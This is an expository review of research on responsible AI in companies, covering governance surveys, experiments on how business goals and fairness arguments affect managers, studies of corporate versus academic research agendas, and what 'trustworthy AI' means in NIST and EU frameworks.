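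Reuel and colleagues tried to measure this gap by giving companies two scores. The organisational score covered areas such as policies, training and support from leaders, while the operational score covered specific measures, such as reducing bias in a model. About 9% of companies reached the top organisational level, but only 0.8% reached the top operational level. Reuel and colleagues conclude that companies are better at planning than at acting.

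That is plausible, but the scoring exaggerates the difference. Companies earned partial credit for partly developed policies but none for partly introduced measures. A company three-quarters of the way through developing every policy and introducing every measure could score 75 out of 100 for organisation and zero for practice.

The operational score also covered only measures against risks that executives had already named, so the survey could not detect concerns, such as fairness, that never reached a company's agenda. Suppose a company names only privacy and has fully introduced all five possible privacy measures. It scores 100. A second company has done the same for privacy but also names fairness, and it has not finished any of five fairness measures. It scores 50, although it protects people just as well and has noticed another problem. Reuel and colleagues found that companies naming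 more risks tended to have lower operational scores, and they suggest that additional risks complicate mitigation. The scoring rule alone could produce some of that pattern.

### Growth goals and the weight given to fairness

Kirshner and Lawson (2025), in *Preventing promotion-focused goals*, ran four experiments to test whether a company's commercial goal changes people's attitude to fairness. More than 400 people took part, according to *How organisational goals can undermine responsible AI implementation*, an article from UNSW Business School, at the researchers' own university. Participants read about a company in digital marketing and retail, and faced trade-offs between an AI system's performance and its fairness or explainability. Some participants read that the company was "striving to be a leader and one of the largest firms" in its field, while others read that it was "maintaining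 its position as a well-regarded firm".

Psychologists call the first kind of goal promotion-focused because it concerns gains, and the second prevention-focused because it concerns avoiding losses. Kirshner and Lawson measured how important participants thought fairness or explainability was for the company's AI. They also measured support for unethical pro-organisational behaviour, management researchers' term for breaking ethical standards to help one's company.

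In Study 1A, the growth goal significantly lowered the importance participants gave to fairness, and in Study 1B it did the same for explainability. The growth goal also increased support for unethical uses of AI, and the lower ratings statistically accounted for this effect. But this doesn't establish that the lower ratings came before the support. A participant might decide that the company should launch its system and then rate fairness as unimportant to justify the decision.

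Study 2A addressed this problem with a moderation-of-process design, in which researchers manipulate the supposed intermediate step, here the values, and check whether the effect of the goal changes as predicted. The results supported the idea that the goal acts through people's values. Study 2B tested the opposite direction and found that, for a company seeking growth, an unethical decision could lower the weight people later gave to responsible AI. The researchers describe a feedback loop in which one compromise makes the next easier. They suggest that a company trying to avoid losses is less prone to this loop because a risky use of AI conflicts with its goal and makes people uncomfortable.

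This is the most direct evidence so far that a business goal can change how people judge fairness. It may help explain why discussions at CarCorp left out applicants' interests. If a sentence about a company's ambitions can make people give fairness less weight, they may ignore it without managers telling them to.

The experiments have some weaknesses, however. The two descriptions differ in reputation as well as growth, so participants may have been protecting the "well-regarded" firm's good name. Both companies were businesses, so the comparison shows the effect of one commercial aim against another. A version with a public hospital or a charity would better test the effect of commerce in general. If the 400 participants were spread evenly over the four studies, each description would have had about 50 people per study. Groups of that size reliably reveal only fairly large effects, and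 when a smaller effect reaches statistical significance, the estimate is usually too high.

Kirshner and Lawson recommend giving teams that develop AI prevention-focused goals. UNSW Business School reports that participants with such goals were more likely to delay a system so that ethical problems could be dealt with. In a real company, though, wanting to avoid losses can also discourage fairness work. For example, a firm may choose not to test for bias because it fears a lawsuit.

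### How managers respond to arguments about bias

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, studied a different influence on managers, the arguments they read about biased algorithms. They ran two experiments, each with about 500 American adults who had management experience. Participants imagined they were executives deciding whether to adopt an AI system. In one case, the system screened job applicants, and 71% of those it recommended were men. In the other, it helped a bank lend to small businesses and charged Black and Latino borrowers slightly higher interest.

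Before their second case in the first experiment, a third of participants read a magazine article arguing that bias in AI is unavoidable, another third read one arguing that algorithms can be less biased than the people they replace, and the rest read nothing. The table shows how each article changed participants' answers compared with reading nothing. The changes are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary.

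| | Bias is unavoidable | AI can be less biased than people |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of recommendation to adopt | −0.28 | +0.19 |
| Expected chance of a lawsuit or publicity problem | +0.19 | −0.12 |
| Expected damage from such a problem | +0.06 | −0.14 |

Only the fall of 0.28 is statistically significant at the 5% level on its own. The difference between the two articles' effects is clearer, both on the recommendation and on the expected chance of a lawsuit or publicity problem. Managers thus seem to have interpreted a moral argument in terms of business risk. When asked to imagine six months of engineering work on the imbalance, they thought such problems much less likely, but those who had read the pessimistic article still recommended the system less than those who had read nothing.

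Their caution would not necessarily have helped anyone, because Cowgill and colleagues based both cases on research in which the existing human process was more biased than the algorithm. They point out that human decisions are also harder to audit, so a company that returns to them may reduce its risk of a lawsuit without reducing the disparity. Telling managers how the existing process compared with the algorithm had a larger effect than either article. In the first experiment, managers who saw this comparison recommended the AI more strongly by 0.65 standard deviations. A fairness metric for the model alone would not have included it.

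The second experiment tested whether managers defer to arguments that look scientific. They read an expert's report for or against the system, either in ordinary prose from a sociologist or with the same points repeated in mathematical notation from a physicist. When the report was critical, the physicist's version made managers less likely to recommend the system, by 0.21 standard deviations, but only when they had to answer yes or no.

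When the report was favourable, the effect of the mathematics on recommendations was −0.21 + 0.27 = 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. Cowgill and colleagues misread their analysis when they write that the mathematics raised recommendations by 0.27 in this case, because 0.27 is the difference between its effects in the favourable and critical reports. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think that presenting a model with mathematics helps a company persuade its managers to adopt it. At CarCorp, too, the formulas in the data scientist's slides persuaded nobody.

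### Choosing not to know

Harvard's D3 research institute describes an experiment on whether people want an AI system's decision explained when the explanation might expose discrimination behind a profitable choice. How often people avoided the explanation depended on their incentives. When the researchers replaced the demographic information with arbitrary details, the gap between the incentive conditions almost disappeared. People therefore seem to have avoided learning that their profitable choices were discriminatory, not just avoided extra reading.

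The experiment supports the claim that commercial goals can keep a concern off the agenda. In the interviews, the law was part of the reason for not looking, but the experiment involved no court case, and its control condition makes mere inconvenience an unlikely explanation. However, individuals in the experiment declined information that someone had already prepared. A company must first decide whether to produce the information, and several people usually have a say in that decision.

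A second experiment removed the question of fairness. Participants considered a loan that an AI system had labelled high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in the applicant's employment, and said how much they would pay for an explanation. They tended to undervalue it because they did not foresee how it would combine with what they already knew. For example, someone who knows why the applicant stopped working can judge whether the gap matters, but only after learning that the gap led to the high-risk label. A manager who turns down an explanation may be protecting profits, but may also simply not realise how useful it would be.

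### From an imaginary company to a real one

Random assignment supports the conclusion that the growth goal and the pessimistic article changed participants' judgements, but it does not establish how large the effect would be inside a firm. The effect could be larger there, because a participant reads one sentence about a company's ambitions, while an employee may hear about growth every week and receive a bonus for it. It could also be smaller, because employees work with lawyers and colleagues who may object, and they may be held responsible for the result.

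Even if opinions in a firm shifted as much as in the experiment, decisions might change little. Suppose managers' enthusiasm for a system follows a bell curve and an article lowers it by 0.28 standard deviations. At a company where managers approve a system only if their enthusiasm is at least the original average, approvals would fall from 50% to about 39%. At a company so keen on AI that managers approve a system unless their enthusiasm is more than two standard deviations below that average, approvals would fall only from about 98% to 96%.

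Experiments with engineers' actual work avoid part of this problem. Cowgill and colleagues cite their own field experiment, *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?*, in which engineers worked on a firm's hiring algorithm. Simple reminders about bias were among the most effective ways to get the engineers to make the algorithm fairer. If a reminder is enough, some neglect of fairness must come from inattention, which a company can correct cheaply and without giving up profit.

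A company could test the influence of its own goals in a similar way. It could give a random half of its product teams a target for recall in each demographic group, in addition to their usual revenue target, and then compare the models the two halves build. The result would apply only to that company, but it would measure what the teams did under real deadlines, including whether they kept to the new target when it reduced their revenue.

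## What research papers study and leave out

Engineers take many of their methods and measures of success from published research, and companies write or fund much of it. If that research neglects a kind of harm, a product team may have no ready way to test for that harm, whatever its goals. To find such gaps, some researchers count papers by subject and by the authors' employers. Others code the papers, which means reading passages closely and using agreed definitions to record what each passage presents as important.

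Counts of papers on a subject can mislead unless they are compared with the total number published. If universities publish 50 papers on harm to patients and companies publish ten, but universities publish five times as many papers overall, the subject makes up the same share of each group's papers. Published papers also differ from the research that companies do. A company may study a harm and keep the results to itself, or its reviewers may stop or alter a paper before it comes out.

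### What 100 influential papers valued

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues published the founding study of this kind, *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, in 2022. They took the 100 most cited papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and annotated more than 3,500 sentences with the qualities each presented as desirable. They began with a short list of ethical principles and user rights, added other values as they came across them, and found 59 values in the papers.

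| What the paper did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Valued performance | 96% |
| Valued generalization (working well on new data or tasks) | 89% |
| Valued building on past work | 88% |
| Valued quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Valued efficiency | 84% |
| Valued novelty | 77% |
| Explained at least partly how the project served a societal need | 15% |
| Discussed possible negative effects | 1% |

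None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Seventeen percent named a societal need without explaining how their research connected to it, and one mentioned possible harm without discussing it.

Two people independently annotated 40% of the papers. They agreed only moderately about which values a paper promoted, but much more closely about whether it justified its project or considered harm. So the low figures at the bottom of the table are more reliable than the exact percentages at the top.

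In these papers, performance usually meant average accuracy, with every prediction counting equally. This affects fairness because larger groups count for more in the average. If a test set contains 900 people from group A and 100 from group B, raising accuracy by ten percentage points for group A adds nine points to the overall score, while the same improvement for group B adds one. A researcher competing for the best score has much more reason to work on group A, even with no commercial motive.

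Birhane and colleagues argue that the dominant values favour those who already have power, including large technology companies. Although 84% of the papers valued efficiency, only 15% valued methods that need few resources. Papers tended to present efficiency as a way to build larger models, which few organisations can afford. The share of papers with a corporate author rose from 24% in 2008–09 to 55% in 2018–19. The share with any corporate tie, through authorship or funding, rose from 45% to 79%, and the share with ties to the largest technology companies rose from 21% to 66%.

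Birhane and colleagues describe these trends as consistent with corporate influence, but they do not test for it. At most four of the 100 papers failed to promote performance. If about half of the papers come from each period, more than nine in ten of the earlier ones promoted it, when most had no stated corporate tie. The later growth in corporate ties therefore cannot have created that emphasis, though it may have strengthened it. Companies can also influence research without funding or writing it, for example by supplying data. Birhane and colleagues quote a sentence about a method tested on Netflix's dataset of more than 100 million film ratings.

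An earlier study, *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020), compared company and university papers directly. It searched 10,772 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and a computer vision conference for words about social impact, and found them no less often in company papers than in academic ones. A word search cannot distinguish a serious discussion from a passing remark, but the result suggests that both groups wrote about social impact in much the same way.

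Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, extended the approach of Birhane and colleagues to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022, using word lists to detect ten values. Papers on operating systems stressed efficiency and performance, while papers on computer vision stressed performance, generalization and novelty. The values a paper stresses therefore depend partly on its subject. Jiang and colleagues did not compare authors with and without company ties. Their method also has a weakness. When Birhane and colleagues tried automatic annotation, they found that it favoured values that are easy to spot.

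### What companies publish about responsible AI

The best evidence that companies have a narrower agenda comes from Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*. They trained a classifier to find responsible AI papers published between 2010 and 2022 by 100 leading universities and 1,771 firms with AI patents. Of the 519 firms that published any AI research, 34.5% published at least one responsible AI paper.

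That figure may partly reflect how few papers many firms publish. Ahmed and colleagues use 2.5% as a reference level for responsible AI's share of AI papers. At that rate, a firm that published ten AI papers would have a 78% chance of producing none on responsible AI. Their comparison of the 100 companies and 100 universities with the most AI papers avoids most of this problem. On average, the companies devoted a smaller share of their work to responsible AI than the universities did, although IBM, Google and Microsoft had rates similar to those of elite universities.

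Ahmed and colleagues compared 391 responsible AI papers written only by company researchers with 10,408 written only by university researchers. Company papers concentrated on explaining models, improving their accuracy and making algorithms fair. University papers gave more space to accountability, moral questions and effects on society, and mentioned human rights and the environment more often. Both groups wrote about privacy. In conventional AI research, companies and universities covered mostly the same themes.

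In these data, companies do study fairness, but mostly as a property of a model. This fits the interviews in which fairness work became a late check on a model's outputs. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that firms favour topics with a clearer route to the market. Making products explainable, for instance, can help firms satisfy regulators and win customers' acceptance.

Their classifier may exaggerate the difference between companies and universities. They trained it to recognize responsible AI research using papers from three specialist conferences, where about four-fifths of the papers had no company author, and the name of the conference or journal was one of its inputs. It could therefore miss product-focused work published elsewhere. However, a keyword search and a language model produced the same overall pattern, so the classifier is unlikely to have created the whole gap.

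Ahmed and colleagues also found that patents cited 88 of the companies' own responsible AI papers and 7,532 of their conventional AI papers. This is weak evidence that firms ignore responsible AI when they develop products, because there were far fewer responsible AI papers to cite and a finding that a company should not build something does not produce an invention to patent. Free software such as IBM's fairness toolkit may also not show up in patent citations.

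### Generative AI after its release

Ahmed and colleagues' data end in 2022, just as chatbots were becoming popular. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so OpenAI received half a paper if two of four authors worked there. Counted this way, the companies had 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578.

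They then searched titles and abstracts for words associated with high-risk uses and with harms that appear after a product is released. The search found 67 corporate papers and 217 academic ones, or 4% and 6% of their respective totals. The table lists the subjects, with rates calculated from the published counts. Some papers may appear under more than one subject.

| Subject | Corporate papers | Academic papers | Corporate, per 1,000 papers | Academic, per 1,000 papers |
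|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical settings | 9 | 53 | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 53 | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 6 | 10 |
| False statements and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 16 | 8 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addictive features | 6 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 7 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| Copyright and the sources of data | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

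Strauss and colleagues found no papers on users becoming addicted to AI systems or forming relationships with them. They found only four on the moderation and filtering that companies add to their products.

The overall gap between companies and universities is small. If the companies had written about these subjects at the universities' rate, they would have published about 93 papers on them instead of 67, and the subjects' share of all the papers would have risen only from 5.6% to 6.1%. Working for a company therefore cannot by itself explain the neglect, because nearly all of it would remain.

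Within that total, companies wrote about false statements and coding errors at twice the universities' rate, and about medicine and misinformation at less than half their rate. Without the papers on errors, the shares are about 3% for companies and 5% for universities. As in the surveys of business leaders, companies seem to attend first to faults that paying customers notice, whereas the people harmed by misinformation may never have used the product.

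The word search is also a rough measure. It counted a paper as medical only if it mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, so it would have missed one that mentioned only patients and diagnosis. But Strauss and colleagues classed only 18% of the finance papers as research on safety or reliability, and the rest could have been about something like forecasting share prices. The 4% and 6% are better read as the share of papers that mention these settings or problems than as the share that investigate harm.

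Safety and reliability made up a larger share of corporate papers (16%) than academic ones (12%). Corporate work concentrated on testing and on alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Research on ethics and bias was much more prominent at universities. According to Strauss and colleagues, companies increasingly treat bias as part of a model's personality, to be adjusted before release, and give less attention to statistical differences in how the model treats groups of people once it is in use.

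The similarity between the two groups may also have a commercial explanation. Companies hold the records of how people use their products and what goes wrong, and they have reason to keep these records private because they could help someone sue. University researchers who cannot see the records will struggle to study harm after a product's release. If so, universities neglect the subject partly because of companies' decisions, and comparing the two groups will understate the influence of business.

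### Whether company priorities spread

Company research is cited more than its volume suggests. In the study by Strauss and colleagues, corporate papers averaged 78 citations and academic papers 22. The nine corporate papers on medical settings had 1,239 citations in total, more than the 880 for all 53 academic ones. Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, found a similar advantage for AI papers with company authors across a much wider range of publications. In responsible AI, Ahmed and colleagues report that half of the 50 most cited papers from the specialist conferences had at least one company author.

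Hagendorff and Meding found that company papers took up fashionable technical topics about two years before academic papers did. Universities may have followed companies' lead, or both may have responded to the same discoveries, with companies moving faster. Citing a paper also doesn't show that a researcher shares the priorities behind it. Thousands of researchers cite the paper that introduced PyTorch, a software library from Meta, because they used the library.

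Funding connects companies to research more directly. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared technology companies' support for academic research with the tobacco industry's, and argued that both create the same kind of conflict of interest. The comparison is a good reason to investigate, but it is not evidence of how the money has affected machine learning.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) uses acknowledgements to trace the funding of about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences, using data from 1998 to 2022. Companies funded 4% of papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, the median company-funded paper received 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with no funding.

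Some of their other conclusions are too strong. They report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding. But they set a separate citation threshold for each group using its h-index, the largest number h for which h papers have at least h citations each, and this number tends to be higher for a larger group. A company-funded paper needed 570 citations to qualify, while a paper with other funding needed 893. They also say that the type of funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations. They got this figure from a correlation of 0.133, which has to be squared, so the true share is under 2%.

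In Gnewuch and Ruas's study, company-funded papers favoured one another by only about 2%, less than the other two groups favoured their own, although the paper's title refers to "greater insularity". Gnewuch and Ruas show that company-funded research is prominent, but they did not examine whether the funding changed what anyone chose to study.

Acknowledgements omit many financial ties. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had recently worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They found that 49% of the papers had ties recent enough to require disclosure under the journals' rules, but only 20% disclosed any. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no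 competing interests, 42% had such ties.

This is a broad test, since one author's past collaboration is enough to count the whole paper. Only 21% of individual authors had a tie. But when Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of academics who had edited the papers, they found that public records had captured only 14% of the years in which a company had funded those academics. Disclosure in machine learning may be even worse. Hagendorff and Meding found that 15–20% of purely academic papers acknowledged a company, but only three of the more than 10,000 papers they searched contained a conflict of interest statement.

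Company ties were unusually common in research on people who share misinformation and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms. Companies that wanted to direct attention to their users' behaviour and away from their products would produce this pattern. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot tell whether company ties changed scientists' interests or companies chose scientists whose interests already suited them. Their findings concern social media research and may not carry over to research on fairness, though researchers in both fields often depend on companies for data.

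### Compute, reviewers and measurement

Computing power is one rival explanation for what AI researchers study. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), Bosten and Kleinberg observe that university laboratories often lack the computing power and data that language research demands, which encourages them to work with companies. This may help explain why companies' involvement has grown and why research on very large models is concentrated in a few places. It does not explain why so few papers look at hospitals, because watching how doctors use a finished model takes permission and time but little computing power.

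Peer review probably matters more. Birhane and colleagues note that authors write conference papers to win over reviewers, some of whom treat a record score on a standard dataset as almost a requirement. Space is also limited, so a paragraph about possible harm leaves less room for results. NeurIPS has since required authors to include statements on broader impact, so some earlier papers may have left out harms because the conference didn't ask about them. But requiring a statement may not change which projects researchers choose.

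Some subjects are also easier to measure than others. A researcher can compare a new model with older ones on an existing dataset and report a single number. To learn whether a chatbot's financial advice made people poorer, she would have to find the users and follow them for months or years. This could help explain why companies publish more on false statements than on misinformation. Anyone with a list of correct answers can count a model's errors, but measuring what a false story does to the public is much harder. University researchers face the same difficulties, which would help explain why their agenda is so similar to that of companies.

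Differences between company and university papers may partly reflect where researchers choose to work. Färber and Tampakis cite earlier research which found that people who worked on deep learning or had more influential publications were more likely to leave universities for companies. Company papers may therefore be cited more partly because companies hired researchers who were already influential. Similarly, someone who enjoys improving models may prefer a company, while someone who wants to study accountability may stay at a university. Their papers would then differ even if no employer suggested a topic.

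Researchers' preferences can also influence companies. *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices* (Ahmed and Jia, 2024) studies more than 8,700 firms and argues that competition for AI scientists, who often support responsible AI, pushes firms to commit to responsible AI principles. A company that publishes many responsible AI papers may be responding to the preferences of researchers it wants to hire.

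### What a causal test would need

To separate influence from selection, a study would have to estimate what the same researchers would have published without the company. One way is to follow people who move to companies and compare them with similar colleagues who stay at universities. The figures below are invented and show the share of each group's papers that deal with harm after release.

| | Before the move | After the move |
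|---|---|---|
| Researchers who joined companies | 20% | 10% |
| Colleagues who stayed | 30% | 28% |

In this example, the gap between those who moved and those who stayed is 18 percentage points in the later papers, but ten of those points existed before anyone moved. Someone who counted only the later papers might attribute the whole gap to the employer. The share fell by ten points among those who moved and by two among those who stayed, so the new job could explain at most eight points. Even that estimate could be wrong, because some people may have decided to change subject before they moved.

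A company could award research grants by lottery among equally qualified applicants. Over the next few years, reviewers who did not know who had won could classify the applicants' papers and compare the winners' with the rest. This would measure the effect of a grant, though probably not the effect of working for the company.

Either study would also need records of proposals that managers rejected and papers that were never published. Without them, a company that blocked research on harm would look the same as one whose staff had lost interest in it.

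Testing the effect of access to data requires a separate experiment. Companies could open their usage records, with suitable privacy protections, to a random half of the university researchers who applied. If those researchers then published much more about harm after release than the other half, companies' control of the data would be one cause of the universities' neglect of the subject.

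## What companies and standards say trust means

Companies also write about trust for audiences outside research, such as customers and investors, and governments publish standards for companies to cite. The word has several meanings in these texts. Angel (2026), in *The Legal Life of Trust*, calls it "the master concept of digital governance". Privacy scholars use it to argue that firms holding people's data should owe them special duties. Online platforms have "Trust & Safety" teams that moderate content, and policymakers now promote "trustworthy AI". All of these uses concern outsiders' trust in a company or its products, whereas CarCorp's staff were deciding whether they themselves should rely on a model.

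### Promises to customers and the public

Business software companies often have a "trust" page where customers can look up security certificates, privacy terms and records of outages. These matter to a bank that relies on their software, since a leak or an outage would harm it directly. But the bank could confirm every item on the page without learning how the software treats the people it scores.

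AI principles usually address a wider audience. *The problem with trust* (Krüger and Wilson, 2022) cites a 2020 review by Cussins Newman of principles from governments, companies and civil society. Many of these were meant to create trust between governments and citizens, between companies and "consumers or users", and between AI researchers and the public. When a bank uses a model to reject a loan applicant, the user is the bank and the applicant is a member of the public, so a developer's promise of fairness only to users would not cover her.

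Some of this language implies more equality between companies and users than exists. Rana el Kaliouby, head of a company that made emotion-detection software, wrote in 2019 of a new social contract with technology "built on mutual trust, empathy and ethics". Krüger and Wilson object that users know very little about such a system, while it constantly gains information about them. Their objection seems fair, because people can hardly hold a company to a contract if they cannot tell whether it has kept its side.

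Published texts can show what a company has promised and to whom, but not what it does. A firm that copies a list of principles and never tests a model would look more trustworthy to a researcher who read only company websites than a firm that tests every model and publishes nothing. Securities filings have a similar limit. Companies write them to inform investors, so a warning that a biased model could hurt profits is evidence that the company sees a financial risk, but not that anyone has fixed the model.

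### Two official lists

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for companies to use voluntarily. An excerpt, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. An expert group's 2019 guidelines for the European Union also list seven items, which McCormack and colleagues used to organise their interviews. The table roughly matches the two lists.

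| NIST, 2023 | EU expert group, 2019 |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient | Technical robustness and safety |
| Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | Accountability; transparency |
| Privacy-enhanced | Privacy and data governance |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| No separate item | Human agency and oversight |
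| No separate item | Societal and environmental well-being |

Both lists include fairness, and NIST means its framework to cover risks to individuals and society as well as to organisations, so both are broader than a promise of security and uptime. But NIST tells companies to balance the characteristics for each system and lets them decide how. A lender could decide that accuracy and security matter most for its credit model, do little about fairness, and still say it had followed the framework.

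Neither list covers the company's intentions. Krüger and Wilson quote Thomas Metzinger, a member of the EU expert group, who later called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only people can be trustworthy. He warned that a robust system would help an untrustworthy company behave unethically more effectively. Adding more technical properties to a list would not address his objection or necessarily produce agreement about the term. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026) says the term still has no widely accepted definition because people with different worldviews understand trust differently.

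The American list may soon change. RiskTemplate's *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a guide for companies, reports that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to revise the framework and remove certain language, though its four core functions will remain. The plan lists references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change for removal. "Fair, with harmful bias managed" uses none of those words, so it may stay. NIST says on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page that the revision is under way, and has also started work on a supplement for operators of critical infrastructure.

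In Europe, the main change has been legal. The 2019 guidelines were voluntary, but McCormack and colleagues describe the EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, as turning many of the same concerns into enforceable rules. Legislators originally planned to phase these in over three years. The Act's stated purpose, in Article 1, is to promote the "uptake" of human-centric and trustworthy AI, but *Beyond Trustworthy AI* points out that the Act sets no explicit goal for human trust.

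Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, argue that the EU has treated trustworthiness as the acceptability of a system's risks. Suppose a developer decides that it is acceptable for a credit model to wrongly refuse one good borrower in 50. The rate may be defensible, but the people refused had no say in it and may have no reason to trust the developer's judgement. Applicants also know better than the developer how a refusal affects them, even if they may not know how to estimate an error rate. The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023), which discusses the Act while it was still a proposal, reports that the three scholars criticised it for leaving judgements about acceptable risk to developers and preferred a more participatory approach.

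In an earlier version of the paper, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2022) also warned that people's trust in AI systems may not match how trustworthy the systems are. A law that makes AI safer could leave the public as suspicious as before, and an official label could make people trust a system more than they should.

### Trust as a means to adoption

Krüger and Wilson argue that governments and scholars increasingly treat trust as a commodity. Machine learning needs data, and people supply much of it by using services. If they distrust a service and stay away, its system has less data to learn from and works worse, which gives them more reason to distrust it. Anyone who wants the system to succeed therefore needs the public's trust early, perhaps before the system has earned it.

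Krüger and Wilson find three ways of writing about trust in AI. Some texts call for blind trust. A World Economic Forum report said that whether people are comfortable with AI "may already be moot", but also that society must keep building trust in it. Other texts treat trust as a natural resource. The Nordic Council of Ministers, for example, called it "a type of gold" for its countries. Still others treat trust as an instrument. A Belgian coalition wrote that without public trust "innovation is off the table". Krüger and Wilson complain that such texts seldom discuss whether the systems deserve trust.

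These quotations show that the attitude exists, but not how common it is or whether it is growing. Krüger and Wilson read more than 100 publications, but they chose them selectively, do not claim they are representative, and give no counts by year. The sample is much better evidence about officials and academics than about companies, because it has 65 journal articles and 29 government strategies or white papers but only two reports from industry consultancies.

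One of Krüger and Wilson's examples also seems less worrying than they suggest. In its strategy, Germany hoped that strong European data protection would build trust in AI and so give European companies an advantage. Krüger and Wilson call this a slippery slope, but the trust is supposed to result from the protection, so a government can want trust for commercial reasons and still try to earn it. They also dislike the words "overtrust" and "undertrust", which they think make trust sound like an ingredient to be weighed. Yet people use those words to compare trust in a system with the trust it deserves, which is the comparison Krüger and Wilson say is missing.

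Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, agree that writers on AI usually value trust as a means to adoption. (Richards works at IBM, which sells AI to businesses.) They argue that the usual theory of trust, which comes from research on colleagues in organisations, doesn't fit the public at all. In that theory, one person forms a belief about another's ability, benevolence and integrity, decides whether to accept the risk of relying on them, and then acts. Later experience corrects the belief.

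Members of the public struggle at each step. They lack the expertise to assess a model, and often don't know that they have encountered one. They don't understand the risks well enough to weigh them. They also don't choose whether to act, because a bank or an employer has already adopted the system. As Knowles and Richards put it, the public "are not users of AI; they are subject to AI". Explaining each model better would help only a little, since nobody has time to assess every system that affects them.

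They propose that the public trusts or distrusts AI as an institution, meaning the system of rules and enforcement around it. They compare this to relying on the white coat that identifies a doctor. Patients cannot judge a stranger's medical skill, but they can reasonably rely on the coat if the profession has standards and punishes doctors who break them. For AI, this would require documents that outside auditors can check and penalties that the public can see. Internal documents written for a company's own ethics board would not be enough.

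This account explains why people might distrust even a well-made model. But it comes from sociological theory, and it doesn't explain how people would tell an effective regulator from one that only looks active. If inspectors looked official but never tested the models, the public could trust AI for bad reasons.

Some advocates of trustworthy AI go further and conclude that once developers have built it, continued scepticism is irrational. Daniel Wilson (2026), of the University of Auckland, criticises this view and the related claim that people who raise fears about AI do their community a disservice. Jacovi and colleagues' definitions give one reason to agree with him. A system may deserve trust even when the people affected have no evidence that it does, and without evidence they are entitled to doubt it.

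### When customers can punish a broken promise

A company could answer many of these critics by arguing that customers will leave if it breaks its promises, so the surest way to keep their trust is to deserve it. On this view, wanting trust for the sake of sales does no harm.

The argument works well for outages. A promise of 99.9% uptime allows just under nine hours of failure a year, and every customer can count those hours. Customers also suffer from the failures, so they have evidence and a motive to complain.

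It works badly when the harm falls on somebody else. Suppose a credit model exaggerates the risk of lending to people from certain neighbourhoods, and the bank charges them two percentage points more interest. On a $10,000 loan, that costs a borrower up to $200 a year. If most of them accept the loan anyway, the bank earns more, so it has no financial reason to punish the model's supplier even if it discovers the error. The borrowers do have a reason to punish the supplier, but they aren't its customers.

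Hidden defects are a different problem, because a supplier can escape the consequences even when its customer loses money. Suppose the model rejects 500 applicants who would have repaid, and each loan would have earned the bank $300. The bank would want to know that it had missed out on $150,000, but it may never find out because it has repayment records only for the loans it made.

Many customers may take suppliers' promises on faith, which makes them unlikely to notice when a supplier breaks one. Of the 15 people McCormack and colleagues interviewed, ten described having to put blind faith in other companies' compliance, and two mentioned financial pressure on auditors to approve it. The participants came from the researchers' own networks, so these numbers cannot be used to estimate how common the problem is.

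The reply is therefore true of only some promises. The law can make it true of more by making the customer pay for harm to other people. For example, if rejected applicants can sue the bank for discrimination, the bank has a reason to demand evidence of fairness from its supplier, and the supplier has a reason to produce it.

### One credit model, three audiences

If a software company sells an American bank a credit model for deciding on personal loans, the bank, the applicants and the bank's regulator all have to rely on the model in some way. Knowles and Richards (2024), in *ACM Techbrief*, write that trustworthiness produces trust only when people perceive it "from their particular perspectives". In this case, the bank, the applicants and the regulator each need different evidence.

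| Audience | What it fears | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Borrowers default, or the software fails | Tests on the bank's own past borrowers, later default rates, security and outage records |
| Applicant | The bank refuses her although she would repay, or charges her too much | The reason for the decision, a chance to correct her records, error rates among refused applicants |
| Regulator | The bank takes risks it does not understand, or breaks the law | Records of who tested the model, what they found and what the bank did about it |

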